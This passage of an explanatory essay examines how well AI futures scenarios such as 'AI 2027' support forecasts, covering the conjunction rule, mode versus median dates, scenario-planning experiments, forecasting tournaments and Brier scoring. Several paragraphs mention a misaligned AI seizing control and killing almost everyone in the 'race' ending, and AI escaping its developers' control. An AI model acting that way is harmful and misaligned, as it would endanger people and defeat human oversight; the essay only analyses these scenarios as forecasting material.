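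Even after the foxes scaled their numbers down to add up to 100%, their forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'. An invented example shows why scaling can fail. An expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. The expert then considers four stories of break-up, at 15% each, and two of staying together, at 45% each. These add up to 150%, including 60 points for break-up. After scaling, the chance of break-up is 40%, twice the original figure, largely because there were more stories about it.

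Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made dramatic change seem more likely was bound to look inaccurate on that question. If the country had split, the same inflated numbers might have looked like foresight. But probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake whatever happened in Canada, and an official who reads five vivid AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake by treating each as quite likely.

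Listing possibilities can also lower people's estimates. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants who also read about seven kinds of flea, each with its own small probability, judged infection less likely than the others did, even though they had seen the total. A scenario team that prints "8%" beside each of seven routes to disaster might therefore reassure readers too much. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes sometimes add up to less than 100%, which is inconsistent with support theory. The direction of the error depends on the presentation, so a team can't correct for it by lowering every estimate.

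### Does a story stand for more than itself?

Defenders of detailed stories often argue that a story stands for a whole class of similar futures, and they don't expect every step to come true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told AXRP that the team had aimed for a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He broadly agreed with the interviewer that the overall shape and pace of AI progress mattered more than the individual events.

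A class of futures can be much more likely than any one story in it. If a reader of the eight-step story cares only about whether AI research becomes many times faster, only the first four steps matter, and they have a 41% chance of all happening. Other routes to the same result would make it more likely. But someone has to define the class before events unfold, or a sympathetic reader could later count almost any rapid progress as "similar". Readers also can't work out the probability of the class from the story, because it depends on all the futures outside the class, which the writer left out.

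A related defence is that a story's main claim can be right even if some of its details are wrong. Readers can test this by changing one detail and asking whether the ending still follows. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland considers that outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AI systems are running everything, so he thinks a different weapon would change little. But the ending does depend on the assumption that the AI is misaligned. In the other ending, the American AI turns out to be aligned and people survive. The case for misalignment therefore needs its own evidence, and readers who reject it have reason to reject the race ending even if the rest of the story convinces them.

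The conjunction rule also applies to a story's main claims. Lifland said the team generally chose what it thought most likely on the big questions of timing, misalignment and government involvement. If each of these three choices independently had a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 22%.

The strongest defence of using stories this way is that someone who has to write out every step may discover that one is missing, which can be a good reason to change a probability. Kokotajlo and colleagues value scenario writing partly because it can make a possibility seem more or less likely than it did before. Lifland said that even the team's failure to write a realistic long slowdown for *AI 2027* was valuable, because it showed how hard things would be if making AI safe took more than a few months.

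A failed attempt to find a route to some future may mean that no route exists, or that the writers didn't think of one. The same group did find a route to a long slowdown the following year, in *Plan A*, though it thought that route unlikely. If many people look for a missing step in a route and find none, the route may well be possible, but events could still take another one.

### The most likely year and the median

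A story needs dates, and the choice of date can mislead even readers who understand that the details are uncertain. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the point by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can be years apart, as in this invented forecast for the arrival of AGI.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
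|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2040 | 23% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | – |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but thinks there is a 75% chance that it will arrive later or never. The median is in 2029, later than the most likely year, because AGI can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive much later. Which period is most likely also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. The row for 2031–2040 has the largest probability in the table, although no single year in it has to be more likely than 2027.

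*AI 2027* has a similar gap between its story and the team's forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but had moved to 2028 by the time the story came out in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's median for AGI at that time as 2031. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the story explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

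Several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with new medians. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, about two and a half years later than his old median in 2028. Measuring from the middle of 2027 instead makes the delay look like about three and a half years. The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts since, and each change should likewise be measured from one median to another.

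Writers have a reasonable case for setting a story in the most likely year. In the invented forecast, a story set in 2027 has a 20% chance of getting the year right, while one set in the median year of 2029 has a 12% chance. An early date also lets the story show what would happen if governments had little time to prepare. But a year in the title looks like a prediction that the event will happen by then, and in April 2025 Lifland thought AGI was about as likely to arrive after 2031 as before. The note of November 2025 would have been more useful if it had appeared beside the title on the day of publication.

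### What a coherent story does support

If a story is coherent, its readers have found no contradiction in it. The strength of this check depends on who read the story and how carefully. Outside readers commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, which was a much better check than an author rereading a draft alone.

A coherent story can also show that a mechanism is conceivable. If someone insists that AI could never escape its developers' control, one consistent account of how it might happen puts pressure on them to say which step is impossible.

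However, a future that is conceivable may not be feasible. In 2025 a novelist could have written a story in which an AI system disproves the Riemann hypothesis by finding a counterexample. Mathematicians could have read it without spotting a contradiction, because nobody yet knew whether the hypothesis was true. The proof of November 2026 shows that no counterexample exists, so the story described something impossible. An AI scenario could contain a similar hidden impossibility, such as a training method that can never work.

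Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can help "to establish the feasibility of outcomes". A scenario can do this when each of its steps is already known to be possible. A defence lawyer, for example, can show that someone else could have entered by describing a route through an unlocked door, because everyone knows that people can walk through doors. Many steps in stories about superintelligence have never happened anywhere, so their feasibility needs separate evidence, such as experiments with existing AI systems.

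Finally, a story can support the claim that a consequence follows if certain assumptions hold. Such conditional claims can be used to set bounds on probabilities, a use of scenarios that Tversky and Kahneman also mention. If a reader gives the assumptions a 10% chance, and the ending a 90% chance once they hold, the ending must have at least a 9% chance overall (0.1 × 0.9). It may have more, because other routes could lead there. The conjunction rule also sets an upper limit on the probability of the whole story. A reader who gives the theft of the model a 15% chance can't consistently give the full story more than 15%. In both calculations, the probabilities come from evidence outside the story.

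None of this works well if the key terms are vague. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that AGI, superintelligence and the "singularity" (a supposed point of runaway technological change) are vague terms that leave room for unfounded claims and extreme scenarios. Grba's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Grba criticizes for describing how a superintelligent system might take over the world without explaining how such a system would come to exist.

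This criticism applies less to *AI 2027*, which defines several milestones on the way to superintelligence and estimates the time between them. Those estimates still depend heavily on judgement, but readers can see what they would have to dispute. The conjunction rule is little help when a writer gives no definition. Each added event makes a story less probable, but a loose enough meaning of "AGI" can make its central claim come true almost whatever happens.

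Careful forecasters run into the same problem. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. When the AI Futures Project later reconstructed his past forecasts, it could only guess that this implied a median of about 2070. It also noted that parity, as the old question defined it, might arrive before AGI as the group now defines it.

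## Do scenario exercises improve forecasts and decisions?

A story doesn't show how likely its events are, but writing or discussing one might still improve people's thinking. Researchers have looked for improvements in how confident people are, how accurate their forecasts are, what they choose to do, and how well their organisations perform. One can improve without the others. For example, an official may leave an AI workshop less sure of when AGI will arrive but forecast it no more accurately. They may also choose a safer policy, and their department may still do badly because of events nobody could have foreseen.

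### Do people become less sure?

Planners often recommend scenarios to correct overconfidence. Widening a manager's forecast ranges helps if they miss the right answer too often, but otherwise it only makes them less useful.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two early experiments with students that gave opposite results on how scenarios affect confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students estimate quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share. After working with scenarios, they put wider ranges around their estimates. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast social trends over five decades, including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who used one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group.

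The MBA students knew more about their subjects, and Schoemaker had no control group, so either difference might explain the conflict. Who writes the scenarios may also matter. In the older research, people tended to become less confident when they had to write their own scenarios and more confident when researchers gave them finished ones. If this holds for AI, experts could become less sure of the future by writing scenarios that make the ministers who read them more sure.

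Schoemaker suggested that scenarios widen people's ranges because people break the conjunction rule. In his account, a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, so people widen their ranges to include it, and one bias partly corrects another. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) write in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that neither Phadnis's team nor their own experiment reproduced the 1993 finding. Schoemaker objected that the later experiments differed from the original. In a reply, Derbyshire and colleagues agreed that the 1993 paper had not tested the conjunction explanation directly and that no single experiment could settle the matter.

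### A day with freight experts

Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students in three workshops at US transport agencies, which intended to use the results in their planning. The participants included heads of freight companies, transport executives from large firms and government planners. They judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports, looking 30 years ahead.

A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario, keeping the mix of employers similar across groups. In the morning, experts with the same scenario watched a video about it, discussed it, and divided 100 points among the investments. They could veto up to three as wasteful. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted. The experts answered the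 original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

In the second workshop, at an ocean port, 69.5% of 285 judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last. Average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale from 0.5 (even odds) to 1 (certainty). In the first workshop, at a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed, but the number that experts called "highly certain" fell only from 158 to 157.

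This is fairly good evidence that scenarios do not generally raise or lower experts' confidence, although gains in confidence on some investments may have cancelled losses on others. The 69.5% is harder to interpret. The researchers had no control group because the agencies needed every expert's advice. People who answer the same 15 questions twice within a week will change some answers anyway, and a day of conversation with well-informed colleagues might have changed many minds without any scenarios. The port experts also had seven levels of confidence, instead of the four in the first workshop, so small changes were easier to record.

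Judgements can also change without improving. Nobody will know for decades which of these investments were wise, and even then luck will have affected how they turned out.

### The pull of a single scenario

The answers from the end of the morning session are more revealing, because each expert had worked with only one scenario by then. At the port, 288 of 404 judgements had changed by that point, and 47% of the changes were in the investment's favour. That share was 63% where the group had voted the investment useful in its scenario, and 31% where the group had voted it wasteful.

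Random changes of mind cannot easily explain this pattern. Some experts may have wanted to stay consistent with the group's votes, which they had just helped to cast. But the experts were asked what the agency should do over the next 30 years, not what it should do if that scenario came true, and the scenario contained no evidence that it would. They had apparently begun to treat the one scenario they had discussed as the future to plan for.

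An AI policy team could make the same mistake. If one official studies only Take-Off, the UK government's scenario of very rapid progress, and another studies only Slow Burn, they may ask for quite different budgets even though neither has learned anything about which future is more likely. Organisers who split a large workshop into one group per scenario should therefore bring the groups together before asking for recommendations.

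Experts were less likely to change the judgements they were most confident in. After the morning session, about 36% of these had changed, compared with roughly three-quarters of the rest. Phadnis and colleagues offer two explanations. Some experts may have received a scenario that matched their expectations and, being already certain, could not become more confident. Others may have dismissed a scenario because it contradicted their views. The second explanation would be a problem for planners, who often hope to persuade such people.

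### Plausible, probable or surprising?

A workshop's wording also affects how far people stretch their expectations. Leaders usually ask for the most extreme outcomes that are still "plausible", expecting this to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that tested this idea in a simulated exercise about either further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market. Participants looked at diagrams of linked causes and gave a low and a high value for the outcome, such as the number of deaths.

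One group of participants had to give extreme values that were still "probable", another had to give extreme values that were still "plausible", and a third had to give values that would be "surprising". The first two groups gave similar answers, and a follow-up analysis found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The third group gave more extreme values.

This is awkward for users of futures cones, which depend on people telling the plausible from the probable. It also suggests an easy change for AI workshops, where a group might think of more dangerous possibilities if the facilitator asked what would surprise them. However, extreme answers are not necessarily accurate. A group that gave surprising dates for the arrival of AGI would have more cases to prepare for but no better estimate of the date.

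### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies began in 2011, in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that one team, the Good Judgment Project, ran on its own forecasters. In the first year, the project randomly assigned nearly 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Forecasters then gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister by a certain date, and could update them until the question closed.

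Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, question their assumptions and draw decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends carefully and watch for overconfidence.

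The published test results imply that scenario training improved forecasters' scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores varied), and probability training by about a third. These effects are small enough that many untrained forecasters still beat many trained ones.

The table gives Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages of a question. The tournament used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2 and is double the usual version for yes/no questions. Lower scores are better. Each figure is a simple average across people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and people in teams.

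| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, while probability training helped throughout, possibly because imagining several futures is most useful when a question is new. Later, forecasters have to decide how much each piece of news should change their estimate, and a longer list of possibilities is little help with that.

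In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed the same first year and found no difference between the courses. Scenario training improved the average Brier score by 11% and probability training by 10%. The analysis covered only 384 people, all of whom had tried more than 30 questions, and a sample that small could easily miss a small difference. Both papers found that scenario training was better than none, but they leave some doubt about whether probability training was better still.

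Data from later years cannot separate the effects of the two courses, because the project merged them. Chang and colleagues found that people with the combined training beat untrained forecasters by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the principles they had used. Those who cited comparisons with similar past events made more accurate forecasts. Citing "wildcards", meaning accidents and other rare surprises, was not clearly linked to accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of randomly assigned groups, because people may simply have cited past events on questions where good comparisons were easy to find.

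Past frequencies can also mislead. In one case, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 15%. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. One surprise is weak evidence about a method, since an event with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

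The tournament tested a course in making scenarios, but it did not test the effect of reading finished ones, which may reduce accuracy. In an experiment on product demand, participants who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions than those who saw only the sales figures. Those given scenarios appear to have focused on whichever one matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other.

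Working in a team improved forecasts more than either course did. In a question's last week, untrained people scored 0.31 working alone and 0.22 in teams. Scenario training only improved the solo score to 0.29. The teams also had some instruction in working together, so discussion may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a group that forecasts better after an AI scenario workshop should not assume that the scenarios caused the improvement.

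### Choosing a different action

People can make better decisions without forecasting any better if they choose actions that work in more futures. In the third freight workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure and choose projects later. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% by the end of the day. The share for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%, and for the most flexible from 7% to 11%.

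The change is large, but the 351 pairs of answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only 27 people and one cautious person could change 13 answers at once. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, so some experts may have guessed what the day of scenarios was meant to teach them. Flexibility also has a drawback. A port that keeps its money in reserve for ten years has no new dock in the meantime, and many of the experts may have thought that America's worn-out infrastructure could not wait.

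In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. A computer tool presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. According to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project page, the forecasts were best-estimate probabilities. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which do reasonably well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

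Whether this is an improvement depends on how likely the worst cases are. Suppose heavy fishing earns £100 million if the stock is healthy and £20 million if it is fragile, while light fishing earns £70 million and £60 million in the same two cases. If there is an 80% chance that the stock is healthy, heavy fishing earns £84 million on average and light fishing £68 million. Light fishing has the higher average only if the chance of a healthy stock is below about 57%. A manager might sensibly choose light fishing anyway if a collapse would be permanent. But someone who always picks the robust strategy will sometimes give up a lot of income to guard against an unlikely event.

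Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to react differently to the same choice when it is described differently. Most people, for example, respond differently to a plan that "saves 60% of jobs" than to one that "loses 40% of jobs". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their decisions themselves, and may have overrated it after working through an elaborate procedure. The framing result is more convincing because it does not depend on their own ratings.

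In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested whether scenarios help people abandon a strategy that has stopped working, using a business game of several rounds in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who first imagined different futures for their industry believed more in a new strategy and were more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. That fits the freight workshops, where the most certain experts changed their minds least.

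But the researchers had designed the game so that switching was right. Outside a laboratory, an old strategy may still be the best one, and an exercise that makes every new idea more attractive could lead a company to drop a good strategy too soon. A fairer test would include some games in which players should keep their old strategy, and would count needless switches as well as missed ones.

For *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016), Bodin, Chermack and Coons asked 170 people how they make decisions in general, before and after scenario projects at ten organisations. On a five-point scale, their average score for intuitive decisions rose from 2.91 to 4.02, and for rational decisions it fell from 3.78 to 2.71. The researchers welcome the shift, comparing the exercise to "creating memories of the future". Others might worry that participants had become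 less likely to describe their decisions as logical and systematic.

In a comparison group of 44 people who took part in no scenario project, scores on both measures hardly changed. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the comparison group started with a much lower score for rational decisions. The large changes in the scenario participants' supposedly settled habits may also mean that they had learned which answers suited the occasion. A record of their decisions at work six months later would be better evidence.

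### Do companies that plan with scenarios do better?

Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning with faster growth, higher profits and a higher return on capital. They point out that the causation may run the other way, since strong firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. Good management could also lead to both scenario planning and better financial results.

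An invented example shows how misleading it can be to compare companies that use scenario planning with those that don't. Of 100 companies, 50 are well managed and grow by 8% a year, and the other 50 grow by 4%. Scenario planning has no effect on growth, but 30 of the well-managed companies use it and only 10 of the others do. The 40 users therefore grow by 7% a year on average, and the 60 non-users by about 5.3%. A consultant could truthfully report that companies with scenario planning grow faster, even though adopting it would not raise a company's growth.

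Practitioners often rely on individual cases instead. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives two. The first is a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. It had considered scenarios in which it could not depend on Enron for growth and had reduced its reliance on it, and it survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. The second is the delivery company UPS, which bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of more than 3,500 shops, the same year, largely because of a scenario called "Brave New World".

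The credit union case is stronger evidence than the UPS case, because a specific scenario led to a specific precaution that later mattered. The UPS case shows only that a scenario can persuade managers to spend money. Neither case shows how many companies prepared for a disaster that never came, or used scenarios and failed anyway. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures too.

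To test properly whether scenario planning improves performance, researchers would have to choose at random which companies adopted it and then follow them all for years. Few companies would agree, many keep their strategies secret, and one oil shock or banking crisis could hide any effect. Some management scholars object to experiments altogether. Henry Mintzberg argued in the 1970s that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues, who found experiments on scenario planning extremely rare, accept that a company is more complicated than a laboratory. But they argue that researchers can test parts of the process separately, as doctors test each treatment in a combination, and use case studies to see how the parts work together.

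Practitioners can also reasonably reply that a one-day workshop may be a poor test of a habit that takes years to develop. Phadnis and colleagues agree that regular use might have a different effect. Shell, for example, used scenarios continually, and one of its planners, Arie de Geus, described the aim as "changing minds, not making plans". But most groups that use AI scenarios read a report, hold a workshop or play a game for an afternoon, so the short experiments are a better guide for them than Shell's experience.

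### From freight and fisheries to advanced AI

These experiments dealt with freight, fisheries, business and world politics, where people have at least some relevant experience. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments with headlines about existential risk did concern AI, but they measured how worried readers were, not how well readers forecast or made decisions.

The finding most likely to carry over to advanced AI is that a single scenario can sway people's judgment. This happened even among experienced people judging their own field, and the effect was stronger when they were less certain to begin with. Many ministers and company directors have no settled view of advanced AI, so one vivid scenario may sway them more than a freight scenario swayed a port manager. But the head of an AI laboratory who has succeeded for years by building ever larger models may be as hard to sway as the most successful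 players in Healey and Hodgkinson's game.

The tournament results probably apply to some AI questions and not others. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Whether a model will pass a certain benchmark score by March is a similar kind of question, and forecasters can use earlier scores as a guide. But there are few past cases to help them judge whether AI research will speed up 25-fold once AI systems run it, which removes much of the advantage of probability training. Scenario training might do relatively better on such questions, since it seemed most useful when forecasters had the least information, but the tournament did not test this.

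The preference for flexible and robust choices may carry over too, but it could do more harm in AI policy. A transport agency that keeps its options open can usually still build the road later. If AI progressed as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a government that waited for more evidence before hiring inspectors might have no time left to hire them. Paying for inspectors now would be the flexible choice, even though they might turn out to be unnecessary. A strategy is also robust only across the futures considered, and AI planners have to decide for themselves which uncertainties to include, whereas participants in the fishery experiment had a tool that set them out.

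Researchers could test much of this by randomly assigning officials to four groups. One would read a factual briefing on AI, one a single story of the same length, and one a set of contrasting scenarios, while the fourth would receive probability training. All four would then forecast whether particular AI events will happen within six months, state their confidence, and choose among several policies. The briefing group would serve as a control, because any reading about AI might improve an uninformed person's forecasts.

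Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people, or 400 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the tournament's scenario training. AI workshops usually draw far fewer officials than that, but Mellers and colleagues recruited about that many people for the first year of their experiment.

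## How are AI scenarios checked against events?

A scenario that runs to 2030 takes much longer to check than a six-month forecast, which researchers can score within the year. By the time the scenario can be checked, officials will have acted on it or ignored it, so readers need ways to find its faults early.

### Checks before the event

Contradictions are the easiest faults to find in a scenario, and teams that build scenario sets routinely look for them. If a scenario depends on a calculation, readers can also change the inputs and see whether the results still make sense.

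An outside reader did this to *AI 2027*. A physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, about the calculation that helped to date the superhuman coder. In one version of it, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time for all the doublings that could ever happen is:

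d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + … = 10d

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of any length after 45 months, and the starting point hardly matters. AI that can do only one-minute tasks today would be less than five months behind AI that can already do one-hour tasks in reaching tasks that take ten working years. This is odd for a method meant to extrapolate from present abilities, and titotal argued that the curve lacked justification.

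One of the authors disagreed about method but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought most of the objections deserved an answer but complained that titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics. His complaint is a fair defence of rough estimates, since officials have to plan around some date, but it doesn't excuse a curve that behaves strangely. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had not fully trusted the model either. Its date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he used 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. The group released a new model in December 2025.

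Agreement between scenarios is useful evidence if their writers worked separately and from different information. AI scenarios seldom meet this condition because many extend the same few trends. One person's methods can also look more independent than they are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when AI would take over coding gave nearly the same answer, but he had guessed the inputs to all three. His group admitted that its existing views might have influenced such guesses.

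Signposts let readers check a scenario as it unfolds. A useful signpost has a date and a threshold, and is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Rising investment in AI is a poor signpost because nearly every scenario includes it. Companies often make predictions without giving signposts. Anthropic, for example, expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the prediction precisely and work out what would have to happen first. The post gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and described the company's lack of intermediate predictions as unfortunate.

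The AI Futures Project did name measures to watch, and in February 2026 it explained where they would stand that year if reality kept pace with *AI 2027*. The leading company would reach annual revenue of $55 billion, and by December AI would complete coding tasks about three working weeks long with 80% success. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September, so revenue passed the forecast early. Task length is far behind. It was just over three hours in May, and in October Todd thought it was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year, compared with the 120 or so hours in three working weeks. Someone who had watched only one of these measures could have concluded that events were ahead of the scenario or far behind it, depending on the measure.

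### Putting odds on a scenario

Probabilities make a scenario easier to check. The forecasting platform Metaculus and FLI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and asked forecasters for probabilities on related questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the organisers can see who changes their mind, which is difficult with separate surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the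 median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 between a 2018 paper and a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were still placing AGI 15 to 25 years away, as forecasters have tended to do.

In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate.

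The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented these shares as the chances of each scenario. A reader objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the corrected wording, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), refers to a percentage of panelists. The same average forecast of that percentage can imply different chances that a majority will choose a scenario. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average forecast would be 23%, but there would be no chance of a majority choosing it. The forecast would also be 23% if everyone saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody would.

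Panelists also choose the closest description, however loosely it fits, so they could choose "rapid" in 2030 even if AI had cured no cancers. Because of the conjunction rule, the rapid account is less likely to come true in full than to be the best match.

In a later wave of LEAP, between April and May 2026, experts estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date alone would make the experts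 seem more confident than they were.

The institute has also asked how likely various harms would be if AI progress followed a given scenario, as it explains in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An expert who thinks rapid progress is unlikely can still say how dangerous it would be, and a minister can combine that answer with someone else's estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

### Scoring the odds

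With p for each stated probability, o for each outcome (1 or 0) and N for the number of claims, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster makes four claims about the coming year, and the first two come true.

| Claim | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model passes 90% on a certain benchmark | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The leading AI company doubles its revenue | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
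| The United States starts licensing AI models | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A Chinese model tops the benchmark | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | **0.135** |

Answering 50% to every claim would score 0.25, so 0.135 is a good result. But four claims are too few to separate skill from luck. If the United States had started licensing models, the score would have been 0.235, hardly better than 0.25.

A forecast's deadline also affects how its score should be read. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI released an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 14 years before the deadline, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The forecast scores 0.16, and would have scored the same if the first solution had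 arrived in 2039. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Todd's forecast was badly wrong, but the experts' better score doesn't show that they expected a solution any sooner, because they were asked about a much later date. Asking for the odds by several dates would have shown more about when they expected one.

### Why stories are harder to score

A story usually has no probabilities, so a grader first has to decide which sentences are predictions. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader of Kokotajlo's 2021 story turned the remark "The hype is building" into a claim about 2022. The reader also used a language model to extract predictions. The model found two that the reader had missed, one of them in a section about a later year, but it overlooked others and merged separate claims.

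Graders also need a rule for predictions that are only partly right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions and grades the previous year's. It counts a prediction as a full hit only if every condition holds. For example, one edition predicted that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue in the United States and affect the 2026 election results. The next report graded this as partial because only the first part had come true. Without this rule, a forecaster could add a safe condition to a risky one and claim full credit when only the safe one came true. Of the report's 69 graded forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones.

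Easy claims can inflate a scenario's accuracy score. If a story makes ten difficult predictions and three come true, it is right 30% of the time. If the grader also counts ten statements that were already true when the author wrote them, the figure rises to 65%. *AI 2027* describes a company that trains its AI to follow a written list of goals and rules. The scenario's own grading conceded that this was already true at publication and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one".

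The choice of forecasts can also lower the success rate. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. One of the misses was a prediction that radiologists would become obsolete. Such predictions tend to attract attention because they are extreme, so a 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate ordinary forecasters are.

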